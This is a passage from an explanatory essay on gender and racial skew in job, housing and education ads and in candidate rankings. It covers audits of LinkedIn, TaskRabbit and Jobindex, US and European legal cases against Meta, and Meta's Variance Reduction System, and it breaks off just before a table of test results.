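The list can also widen the gap that produced it. Suppose the recruiter clicks on one in ten of the people they notice, regardless of gender. Under the middle formula, the men get about three and a half times as many clicks as the women. If the platform trains its next model on those clicks without adjusting for position, the model will learn that recruiters prefer men. Engineers can correct for this by comparing each person's clicks with what their position would normally attract. But that doesn't help if recruiters click on men more often than on women in the same position, because the model will learn a preference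 that no employer wrote into a search.

### What an auditor can reuse

Much of the ad auditor's method also applies to rankings. The auditor must choose a baseline in advance, usually infer gender from names or photos, and work out how large a gap chance could produce. Rankings are easier to audit in one way, because the auditor sees the individual people on the list instead of a platform's totals.

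Candidate search has no direct counterpart to paired ads, because the auditor doesn't supply the candidates that the platform ranks. The closest substitute is a pair of invented profiles that differ only in gender, which Zhang and Kuhn used to test Chinese job boards. Behzad and colleagues tried to create profiles on LinkedIn, but its spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

Otherwise, the auditor has to collect real search results and compare men and women whose profiles look similar. This comparison can't control for factors that only the platform has data on, such as how quickly someone answers messages. The simple Z-test for ads doesn't work here. It assumes independent draws, but a person can only move up a list if someone else moves down. Treating each search as one observation is safer. The budget experiment has no equivalent for rankings.

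### Two early audits

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, collected search results from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. They tested whether men and women with similar profiles ranked differently, and whether men as a group ranked differently from women. They controlled for, among other things, education, experience, willingness to relocate and how well a candidate's skills and job title matched the search. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar profiles, though the sites did not seem to use gender itself as an input. But Chen and colleagues could only control for what the sites displayed, so the gap could reflect a difference in behaviour that the sites did not show.

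Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, studied TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for household jobs, and Fiverr, which sells online services such as logo design. They collected about 13,500 profiles in late 2015 and paid people to label each worker's apparent gender and race from the photo. On TaskRabbit, white men had an average position of 6.5 out of 15 and Black men 7.4, according to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*. After controlling for experience, activity and ratings, white women also ranked lower than white men, but Black women ranked higher. Which groups ranked lower varied by city. On Fiverr, rank was not significantly related to race or gender.

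The researchers found no sign that TaskRabbit intended any of this. They thought its software had probably learned from customers' ratings, reviews and clicks, since white women received 10% fewer reviews than comparable white men and Black workers received slightly lower ratings. That is plausible, but their data give it limited support. On TaskRabbit, the number of reviews had no significant relationship with rank. On Fiverr, Black workers received 38% fewer reviews than comparable white workers, yet the rankings showed no racial pattern. Clicks may explain the TaskRabbit pattern, but outsiders can't see them. The TaskRabbit results are also less certain than they look, because the same workers appeared in many of the 13,420 search results and the analysis seems to count each appearance as separate evidence.

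### LinkedIn's account of its own rankings

LinkedIn's job ads showed little sign of gender skew in 2021, but by then the company had found a skew in its job recommendations. MIT Technology Review described the case in *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021). LinkedIn's models didn't use name, age, gender or race, but they did use behaviour, and ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that required more experience than they had, while women tended to apply only when they met the requirements. John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, said the system might therefore recommend more senior jobs to one group than to another equally qualified group.

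This is a very clear example of a skew that nobody asked for, because employers wanted suitable applicants, LinkedIn wanted more applications, and its engineers had deliberately left gender out. However, the account comes from a former executive and gives no figures. LinkedIn responded in 2018 by adding a second system that makes the gender mix of the results representative before sending them out. Among its competitors, Monster relied on employers to report whether it had sent them a representative set of candidates, and CareerBuilder taught employers to avoid words such as "rockstar", which it had found put women off.

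LinkedIn published much more about its recruiter search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe an algorithm that reorders the list after the main model has scored everyone. Its target for each gender is that gender's share of all the candidates who meet the recruiter's search criteria. It then fills the list from the top:

1. Multiply each gender's target share by the current position and round down. This is the minimum number of people of that gender who should have appeared so far.
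2. If a gender is below its minimum, add its highest-scoring remaining candidate.
3. Otherwise, add the highest-scoring candidate of any gender that is still below its target rounded up.

For the ten people in the example, the new order is man, woman, man, woman and so on. The list now meets the standard at every position. But the man comes first in every pair, so under the middle formula men still get 61% of the attention, down from 78%.

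LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, got the reordered lists. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured MinSkew, which takes whichever gender falls furthest short of its target and gives the logarithm of its actual share divided by its target share. For the top 100 candidates, average MinSkew improved from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, that means the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. (The paper defines the measure with natural logarithms, but its own worked example fits base 10, which would put the starting figure at 55%.)

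The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that candidates answered positively, didn't change significantly. So the original skew doesn't seem to have helped recruiters by these measures. LinkedIn did not report whether the people hired were better or worse.

### Checking LinkedIn from outside

Behzad and colleagues bought access to a basic version of the recruiter tool and collected results for 78 searches in New York between December 2024 and May 2025, covering about 26,000 candidates. The average MinSkew was −0.360 for the top 25 candidates and −0.213 for the top 100, meaning that the underrepresented gender had about 70% of its expected share in the top 25 and 81% in the top 100. Both figures are significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported.

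Part of the shortfall would appear even in a random order, though, because the top 25 places will rarely match both genders' expected shares exactly, and MinSkew counts a shortfall for either gender. If women were 30% of the candidates, a random order would produce an average MinSkew of about −0.2. The comparison therefore shows that these lists didn't meet LinkedIn's 2019 standard, but it exaggerates how far the system favoured one gender.

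The direction of the gap is better evidence. In the searches for which the researchers could retrieve the full list, women were almost always the underrepresented group in the top 25. When the researchers shuffled the lists at random, the difference between men and women was much smaller.

The imbalance had nearly disappeared by the third or fourth page of results. Behzad and colleagues take this as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its rankings by gender, but less effectively at the top. The evidence is weak because some lists had fewer than 200 people, and the first 100 names on a short list are bound to resemble the whole. The basic tool also hides candidates who are too distant from the account holder's connections, so a recruiter with the full version may see a different mix.

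When the team repeated many of the searches over five days, women in the top 25 were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out on a later day. A recruiter who comes back to a search is therefore less likely to find the same women there than the same men, a problem that can't be seen in a single list.

### Recommenders in Denmark and China

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, tried to take gender out of recruiting. In 2021 it stopped asking new job-seekers for their gender and removed names and photos from the search results that its recruiters see. In 2023 it added a recommender that scores how well each CV matches a job and suggests 100 candidates. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex's recruiters looked for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. The recommender offered suggestions for every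 vacancy, but the recruiters skipped them for 21,695. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for available men, so 1 would mean parity:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped its suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at its suggestions first | 0.85 |

The first row assumes that, for each job, recruiters contacted the same number of people as they actually did, but chose only the recommender's top suggestions. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from data from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, the training data still reflected recruiters' old preferences after Jobindex hid candidates' gender from them.

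Their baseline is every CV available online, whether or not the person is qualified, so a month with many openings in male-dominated fields would lower the ratio even if the ranking were neutral. This can't fully explain the recruiters' own choices, because when the researchers compared people within the same job category, recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 categories.

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and the recommender together produce the fairest lists. The evidence is weaker here, because recruiters decided when to look at the suggestions. The recommender's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. So most of the difference between the two groups of recruiters may have existed before they did anything.

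Zhang and Kuhn avoided this problem with their matched profiles on Chinese job boards. The gaps in pay and experience were tiny, largely because 87.6% of the ads shown to the man and the woman in a pair were the same. Across all recommended jobs, the ads shown to women contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared only the jobs shown to only one gender, and the difference was 0.58 standard deviations. The two figures agree, since 12.4% of the ads differed and 12.4% of 0.58 is about 0.07.

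The gaps existed before the invented job-seekers had clicked on anything. Since the profiles differed only in gender and a matching name, the boards must have been using gender as an input, which China allows. So the skew was partly requested, although possibly nobody asked for women to see more ads that mention beauty. The job-seekers then applied for the top ten recommended jobs in each of six rounds, and the gap in stereotypically female language grew. This is direct but modest evidence of the feedback that the TaskRabbit researchers could only suspect.

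### When a language model does the matching

Newer recommenders often turn a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, tested six such models for Randstad, a staffing company. Adapting a base model to its task by training it to imitate another model significantly increased gender bias on a benchmark of short biographies. Training the same base model to make yes-or-no classifications caused no significant change. An engineer could therefore increase gender bias through a technical choice that seems unrelated to gender. But the benchmark doesn't rank real candidates, so it can't show how many women would lose a place on a shortlist.

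Other researchers ask a chatbot-style model to act as the recruiter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job postings and tested six freely downloadable models, all from 2025 or earlier. When a posting stressed qualities such as assertiveness, the models gave female candidates lower recommendation scores, though an employer who asks for someone assertive probably isn't asking for a man. Coded language that hints at excluding some groups had a much larger effect on the scores of non-white candidates, but an employer who writes that way may well intend to exclude people.

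Most of the effect came from explicitly giving the models the candidate's gender or race. A designer could remove that label, but LinkedIn's experience suggests this might not be enough once a system also learns from people's behaviour.

In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), ChatGPT-5 suggested jobs for invented young job-seekers with similar backgrounds. The job titles and industries it suggested did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives it used to describe the job-seekers did.

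## Judging whether a skew is unlawful and who answers for it

A court can accept every figure in an audit and still find nothing unlawful. US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and each requires different proof.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. An employer that targets a job ad at men only has done this. The plaintiff usually has to prove intent, though not ill will. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a company required high school diplomas for jobs that people without diplomas were already doing well. Under Title VII, such a case has three steps:

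1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

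Job requirements can be a defence to either claim, but the standards differ. An employer that openly prefers one sex has to show that the job requires a person of that sex, as a film role might, and Title VII has no such exception for race. A neutral rule is easier to defend. For example, an employer can require truck drivers to hold a licence even if fewer women have one.

A disparate treatment claim is a poor fit for a skew that nobody asked for. The employer targeted everyone, the engineers may have removed gender from the inputs, and the optimizer is software, so it is hard to say whose intent the plaintiff should prove. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The delivery algorithm is the specific practice being challenged, and paired ads are good evidence that it causes the disparity.

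The platform or employer would then have to justify the result. The matched job ads make it hard to argue that the optimizer was selecting only for qualifications. Cost is a better argument, since an evenly split audience brought a sixth fewer clicks in the earlier example. But clicks don't show whether people are qualified, and I doubt that a saving of that size counts as a necessity. Meta already adjusts the delivery of US job ads, so it would struggle to argue that no alternative exists.

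The size of the disparity matters too. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Nothing requires a court to apply this to ads, but the haulage firm's ad, which reached 450 women and 550 men, shows how much would depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Women's share of baseline | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
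|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.82 |
| Adults in the town | 52% | 0.76 |
| Eligible audience | 55% | 0.67 |
| People online while the ad ran | 45% | 1.00 |
| Holders of the required licence | 30% | 1.91 |

The ad passes if the baseline is equal shares but fails if it is the eligible audience. If the baseline is licence holders, men have the complaint.

### The platforms' defence

The platforms' best argument is that viewers benefit from relevant ads. People see a limited number of ads, and most would rather see ones that interest them. Interests differ on average between men and women and between age groups, so almost any useful prediction of them will correlate with a protected trait. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, which supported Facebook in a California case, argues that some correlations are "likely inevitable even absent purposeful exclusions". It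 also argues that platforms face something close to strict liability if plaintiffs can use those correlations as evidence of intent.

Platforms can also point to the advertiser, which writes the ad, picks the picture and chooses the objective that the optimizer then pursues.

Meta also says it already bars advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender. Dotto reports in the CNN article *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the restrictions apply in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories.

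The last defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute that prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A newspaper that decides which readers get which advertising supplement is doing a publisher's job, and Facebook arguably does the same job faster. In *Force v. Facebook*, a 2019 case about terrorist content, a federal appeals court in New York accepted much of this argument, holding that using algorithms to match content with viewers is part of publishing.

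Each of these arguments has some merit. The one based on the ban on gender targeting is the weakest, because the ban restricts what advertisers do and the skew arises afterwards. Courts and regulators have had to address the others at more length.

### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook member who wanted life insurance, sued the company in 2020 on behalf of women and older people. She alleged that one insurer's ad had gone only to people aged 25 to 45 and another's only to men aged 30 to 49. Those exclusions came from targeting, but she also alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. To support this, she cited research, including a finding of skewed delivery despite neutral targeting and a study of more than 100,000 ads in which credit ads tended to reach a larger share of men.

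She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which in a case like hers prohibits only intentional discrimination by businesses. The trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that Facebook's tools were neutral and at most had a disparate impact.

In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* The judges reasoned that a tool that expressly uses age and gender to choose an audience isn't neutral, so Liapes had alleged intentional discrimination. They added that statistics on skew can help prove intent but aren't enough alone.

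The judges also rejected the relevance defence. They accepted that matching ads to viewers might be a legitimate aim, but held that this didn't defeat the claim. A business can treat customers differently based on conditions that anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon, but not based on personal traits, even if doing so is profitable.

Facebook required advertisers to set an age range and gender, although the default included all adults. It also advised them that they might want to exclude men if most of their customers were women, and it alone sent out the ads. The court held that these facts, if true, could also make Facebook liable for aiding the insurers' discrimination.

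Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, accuses the court of ignoring the difference between publishing an ad and selling a product, and points out that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender. The first objection has some force, because Liapes could still buy the insurance elsewhere. The second seems weaker to me, because even if an insurer has good reason to charge a woman a different price, that doesn't justify keeping her from hearing about the policy.

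Meta asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. It argued that no one had ever held that ad targeting violates a general anti-discrimination law like this one, according to MediaPost's *Recent Ruling Against Meta Threatens Ad Targeting, Tech Industry Warns*. Szabo (2023) supported the request on behalf of an industry group in *NetChoice Amicus Letter Liapes v Facebook Inc*, warning that the ruling would undermine every business that advertises online. The court denied review on 10 January 2024 (Outten & Golden, *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*, 2024). It also denied a request to stop the opinion from serving as precedent, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The opinion therefore binds California's trial courts.

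But the Court of Appeal was only deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that Liapes's allegations were true. No ruling on the merits seems to have followed.

The reasoning also depends on the claim that the algorithm uses age and gender directly, which leaves a gap where this kind of skew is hardest to catch, when the software relies on proxies. If Facebook proved that its software never receives a viewer's gender and sorts people by proxies instead, the tool would look neutral. Liapes would be left with a disparate-impact claim, which the Unruh Act doesn't allow. A platform could therefore remove gender from its inputs, keep most of the skew and have a better defence than before.

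### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

The European cases began with job ads that Global Witness ran as tests. It aimed the British ads at all UK adults, so only Facebook's software could narrow the audience. Global Witness took the skewed results to Britain's equality regulator, along with an opinion from the barrister Schona Jolly that they created "a strong suspicion" of a breach of the Equality Act.

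In early 2023, Global Witness ran ads in France and the Netherlands over two-day periods. Ekklesia reported that in the Netherlands, 97% of the people shown a receptionist job ad were women, and 79% of those shown a chef job ad were men. A surplus of either sex online could hardly explain both figures. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, then asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to rule on whether Meta's algorithm discriminated by gender or age.

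On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to people in the Netherlands. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarizes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so the provider must not discriminate in supplying it. Global Witness's tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

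This shift in the burden of proof helps outsiders a great deal. Global Witness couldn't establish what caused the skew, but under this rule Meta, which has the data, had to explain it.

The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralize any it found. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* connects this duty to how the software learns from clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes if nobody checks. A platform therefore can't defend itself by saying it never intended the result, or that it stopped advertisers from asking for it.

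I think the duty to monitor is the strongest part of the ruling. The finding of discrimination is more open to challenge, because the tests compared jobs with different requirements. Meta had the chance to prove that qualifications explained the skew, but the institute found Meta's evidence inadequate.

The label "indirect" is also debatable. Dotto quotes a passage in which the institute recorded Meta's acknowledgement that "the gender data point can be part of the algorithm". If the software uses a viewer's gender to decide whether to show a job ad, that looks like direct discrimination. The California judges treated similar allegations as claims of intentional discrimination. The label matters because European law accepts far fewer justifications for direct discrimination.

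The ruling isn't legally binding, but experts Dotto consulted said judges will have to consider the institute's findings if the dispute goes to court. One of them, the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker, said the ruling could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. Meta declined to comment.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint from Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It decided that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and that this was indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the decision, Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's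 ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported on 4 November. According to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*, the company was assessing its options and had three months to act.

Meta could reject the decision because it isn't binding either. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), when someone ignores a recommendation, the authority can order specific measures by a deadline, and if that fails, it can publish a report naming the offender in France's official journal. It can also submit its analysis to a court, as it did in 120 cases in 2025. The three months ended in January 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta complied or the authority took further action.

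### College ads in Washington

The case that depends most directly on ad delivery concerns colleges. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, filed *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) in the local court of the District of Columbia. It alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black people and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white people, the pattern the education audit found. The complaint doesn't challenge advertisers' targeting.

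The suit combines two District laws. The Human Rights Act forbids businesses to deny people equal enjoyment of a service because of race, and the consumer protection law lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers. Meta tells people that it shows them the ads most relevant to them, but the Center alleges that it deceives them by selecting education ads partly by race and not disclosing this. If the Center can prove this, Meta's preferred defence, that it shows people relevant ads, becomes part of the case against it. Under the provisions at issue, the Center doesn't have to show that Meta meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled.

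On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let both claims proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Meta had argued that the Center alleged neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams held that it was enough to identify a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and allege that it caused a disparity. She left for later whether Meta could justify the disparity.

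Her answer on Section 230 is more useful for future cases than California's. The California judges relied on an earlier case against Roommates.com, which required people looking for housing to state traits such as gender and then used those traits to filter the listings. They concluded that Facebook had similarly helped to develop the unlawful content. That reasoning fits ad delivery poorly, because the optimizer doesn't change the ad's text.

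Williams followed a colleague's ruling that Section 230 covers only harm that comes from particular third-party content, so she didn't need to find that Meta had created any content. The college ads were harmless in themselves, and the alleged harm came from Meta's decision about who should see them. Meta would have had nothing to steer without the ads, but Williams didn't think that was enough for immunity.

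It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. A social media feed consists largely of decisions about who sees what, and if those decisions aren't publishing, Section 230 protects platforms much less than they have assumed. The law firm Pillsbury raised a similar worry, warning that uncertainty could discourage useful algorithms, after *Vargas v. Facebook*, a 2023 federal appeals decision that denied Facebook immunity over housing ads. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by withholding immunity only when the choice of audience itself breaks a law, such as when a company distributes opportunities by race.

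Neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the question when Williams ruled. Meta keeps raising the defence elsewhere, including in a suit by state attorneys general about children's use of its platforms rather than ads. A federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in that suit in August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026).

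The July 2025 order appears to be the latest published ruling in the Equal Rights Center's case. It does not bind other courts, and the Center still has to prove its allegations. Meta has pointed out that the complaint contains "zero factual allegations" about how many Black people in the District received such ads. The education audit can't fill that gap because its audiences came from North Carolina and Florida.

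### Advertiser, platform, both or neither

All four cases target the platform, but an employer may be liable as well. AlgorithmWatch warned in 2020 that advertisers who use these systems could be breaking the law. In *Recruiter of computer?*, the Dutch College voor de Rechten van de Mens tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm discriminates while recruiting for them, even by accident.

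This seems harsh on an employer who targeted everyone and can't see the platform's predictions, but Facebook does report the gender of an ad's audience. If the report shows 90% men, the employer can also advertise elsewhere, and if it keeps recruiting only through that ad, it has begun to choose the result. Race is different because the employer gets no such report.

Plaintiffs also have legal reasons to sue employers. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, so a plaintiff who sues a platform under it has to show that the platform is one of these. Real Women in Trucking, a group of women truck drivers, has tried to hold Meta responsible under the statute by filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The group's lawyers at Gupta Wessler say the charge relies on Meta's own data about who saw employers'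 job ads.

I would assign responsibility according to what each party controls and can see. When an employer asks only for reach, the platform should answer for a skew that its own predictions cause. When the employer asks for clicks, both contribute to the skew, but the platform knows much more about the consequences. The worst outcome is that neither is liable and a woman who never saw the job ad has no claim. A law limited to intentional discrimination can easily produce that outcome, because the employer didn't know about the skew and the platform didn't intend it.

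### Enforcement in late 2026

The US federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the doctrine that fits these cases best. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, so Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* overstates the policy when it describes the government as "abandoning civil rights protections", but the description is close to the truth for a skew that nobody intended.

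An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Workers can still sue after the EEOC closes their charge, and home-seekers can go straight to court. State and local laws remain available, though the order told the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose this kind of liability.

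Private plaintiffs have less money than the government and can't demand a company's records before they sue. The early rulings in California and Washington are therefore valuable, because once a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can ask the court to make Meta hand over evidence, potentially including the predictions and bids that outside auditors have never been able to obtain.

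## Correcting the skew inside the platform

Lawsuits have twice led Meta to change how its software picks audiences. In 2019 it removed gender and other personal traits from a targeting tool's inputs, but the tool kept picking much the same people. In 2023 it began to measure each housing ad's audience while the ad was running and to adjust the bids. That reduced the skew, though it seems to have made the ads more expensive.

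### A tool without gender

The National Fair Housing Alliance and several other organizations sued Facebook in 2018 because landlords could hide housing ads from protected groups. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook removed gender, age and postcode from the targeting options for job, housing and credit ads. It also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds Facebook users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as its customers.

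For these three kinds of ad, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which did the same job with fewer inputs. The new tool couldn't use the age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school or zip code in a person's profile. It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and what the person did online.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made a difference. They made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women, and used both tools to find a similar audience for each list. They then showed the same ad for Google's search page to each audience. When the list contained only women, the ad reached 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. When it contained only men, the audience was over 99% male with the old tool and over 95%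 male with the new one. The tools differed even less on age. When everyone on the list was 18 to 24, the people reached were 21.9 years old on average with either tool.

Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers built separate audiences from 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They used Facebook's reach estimates to work out how much each audience overlapped with two much longer lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters. The Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62% of the longer Black list and 12% of the white one. The Lookalike audience included 61% and 16%, so the Special Ad tool, which doesn't use zip codes, separated the groups slightly more in this test. But when the team repeated the test with 20 samples of each group, the Special Ad tool's racial skew was slightly smaller than the Lookalike tool's. Most people in these audiences were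 on neither list, so the researchers call the result only suggestive.

Removing gender had little effect because the tool looks for whatever distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else. If they are all women, it finds traits more common among women, such as following certain pages, and so selects for gender without receiving it as an input.

Features that are each a weak clue to someone's sex can be a strong clue together. Suppose half the population is female, and there are ten habits, each of which 60% of women and 40% of men have, and which are otherwise unrelated. Someone with a given habit is only 60% likely to be a woman. But 4.6% of women have at least nine of the ten, compared with 0.17% of men, so an audience of those people would be 97% women. Real habits overlap, which weakens the effect, but Facebook can use far more than ten.

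The team also acted as an employer looking for people like its own staff. They chose Facebook, whose employees had email addresses ending in @fb.com, and generated every address with two to five letters before the @ sign. Facebook matched 11,000 of these 12.4 million addresses to accounts. When the team aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

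An employer that asks for people like its current staff has partly asked for the same gender mix. But it could reasonably have expected a tool without gender as an input to find people with similar skills and a more even gender mix. The researchers believed that Facebook had built the tool as agreed, so the problem was the agreed remedy itself.

The settlement also did little about delivery, which comes after targeting. When the team aimed two more ads at the audience built from random phone numbers, 72% of the people reached by the ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those reached by the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

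### A settlement about results

The next settlement also covered ad delivery. The US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued and settled. This was the Justice Department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. In its complaint, the department objected to the targeting options, the Lookalike and Special Ad tools, and Meta's use of traits such as race and sex in deciding who saw an ad.

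In its settlement with the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also had to build a system to make the mix of people who saw a housing ad, by sex and race, closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. If the department had found the system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone ahead.

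The 2019 settlement restricted what Meta's software could use, while this one set a standard for the results and left the method to Meta. Meta called its method the Variance Reduction System (VRS), launched it for US housing ads in early 2023, and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica the settlement showed that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will". Meta has since used VRS to reduce the skew, but eliminating it has proved harder.

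### How VRS decides which bids to change

For each ad, VRS compares two ratios. One is a group's eligible ratio, the baseline that came to 55% for women in the haulage firm's town. The other is its delivery ratio, which is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. VRS then calculates what Meta calls the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

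Suppose 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, but the eligible audience is half men and half women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression changes the shares of two groups.

For race, VRS uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. If their eligible ratios are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and an ad's delivery ratios are 12%, 16%, 62% and 10%, the differences are 8, 4, 12 and 0 percentage points. The variance is therefore 12%.

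VRS updates its measurements only after a batch of impressions and adds random noise to the counts to protect viewers' privacy. It estimates race from surnames and zip codes. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta has not disclosed the batch size or the strength of the privacy guarantee.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta then decides whose bid to change without giving the software a viewer's race or gender. They all worked for Meta, though one of them, Miranda Bogen, had also co-written *Discrimination through optimization*.

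Meta first trains a model to predict clicks on ads, leaving out inputs that contain protected traits or come directly from them. This model turns each viewer's activity into a list of numbers. A second model, the controller, uses that list and information about which groups the ad is currently underserving to determine whether to raise the bid for that viewer.

The controller learns from simulated auctions built from records of real ones. Each batch of raised bids earns a point for every impression to an underserved group and loses a point for every impression to an overserved one. The controller receives only the noisy total for each batch, but it learns to estimate how much each viewer contributed. If batches with many viewers who follow certain pages keep scoring well when women are underserved, it learns to raise the bid for people who follow those pages.

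VRS therefore depends on the same kind of proxies that made Special Ad Audiences fail. If people's activity weren't correlated with their gender or race, the controller would have no basis for choosing which bids to raise. VRS presumably also makes mistakes about individuals. A woman whose activity resembles most men's may see fewer job ads because of VRS, even while it increases women's share of the audience.

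Meta trains one controller for gender and another for race, and VRS raises the bid only if both indicate an increase. Otherwise, the simpler of two versions that Meta tested leaves the bid alone, and the other lowers it. As the paper describes it, the second version would lower the bid even when only one controller indicates an increase, so it could lower the bid for a viewer in an underserved racial group because the ad was already reaching too many people of that viewer's gender.

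VRS changes a bid by multiplying it:

total value = bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality

In the first worked auction, the job ad was worth 0.07 for a man and 0.05 for a woman, so it lost every slot for women to a rival worth 0.06. If VRS multiplies the bid for a woman by 1.5, the ad's value becomes 2 × 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 and it wins. If VRS halves the bid for a man, the value falls to 0.04 and the ad loses.

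Meta chose a fixed multiplier for raising bids that would have moved a housing ad to the top in about 40% of past auctions, and another for lowering bids that would have moved one to the bottom in about 85%. VRS was therefore much better at preventing impressions than at winning them.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on Meta's platforms for two weeks, counting the ads whose variance exceeded 10%. The figures are reductions relative to ads without VRS:

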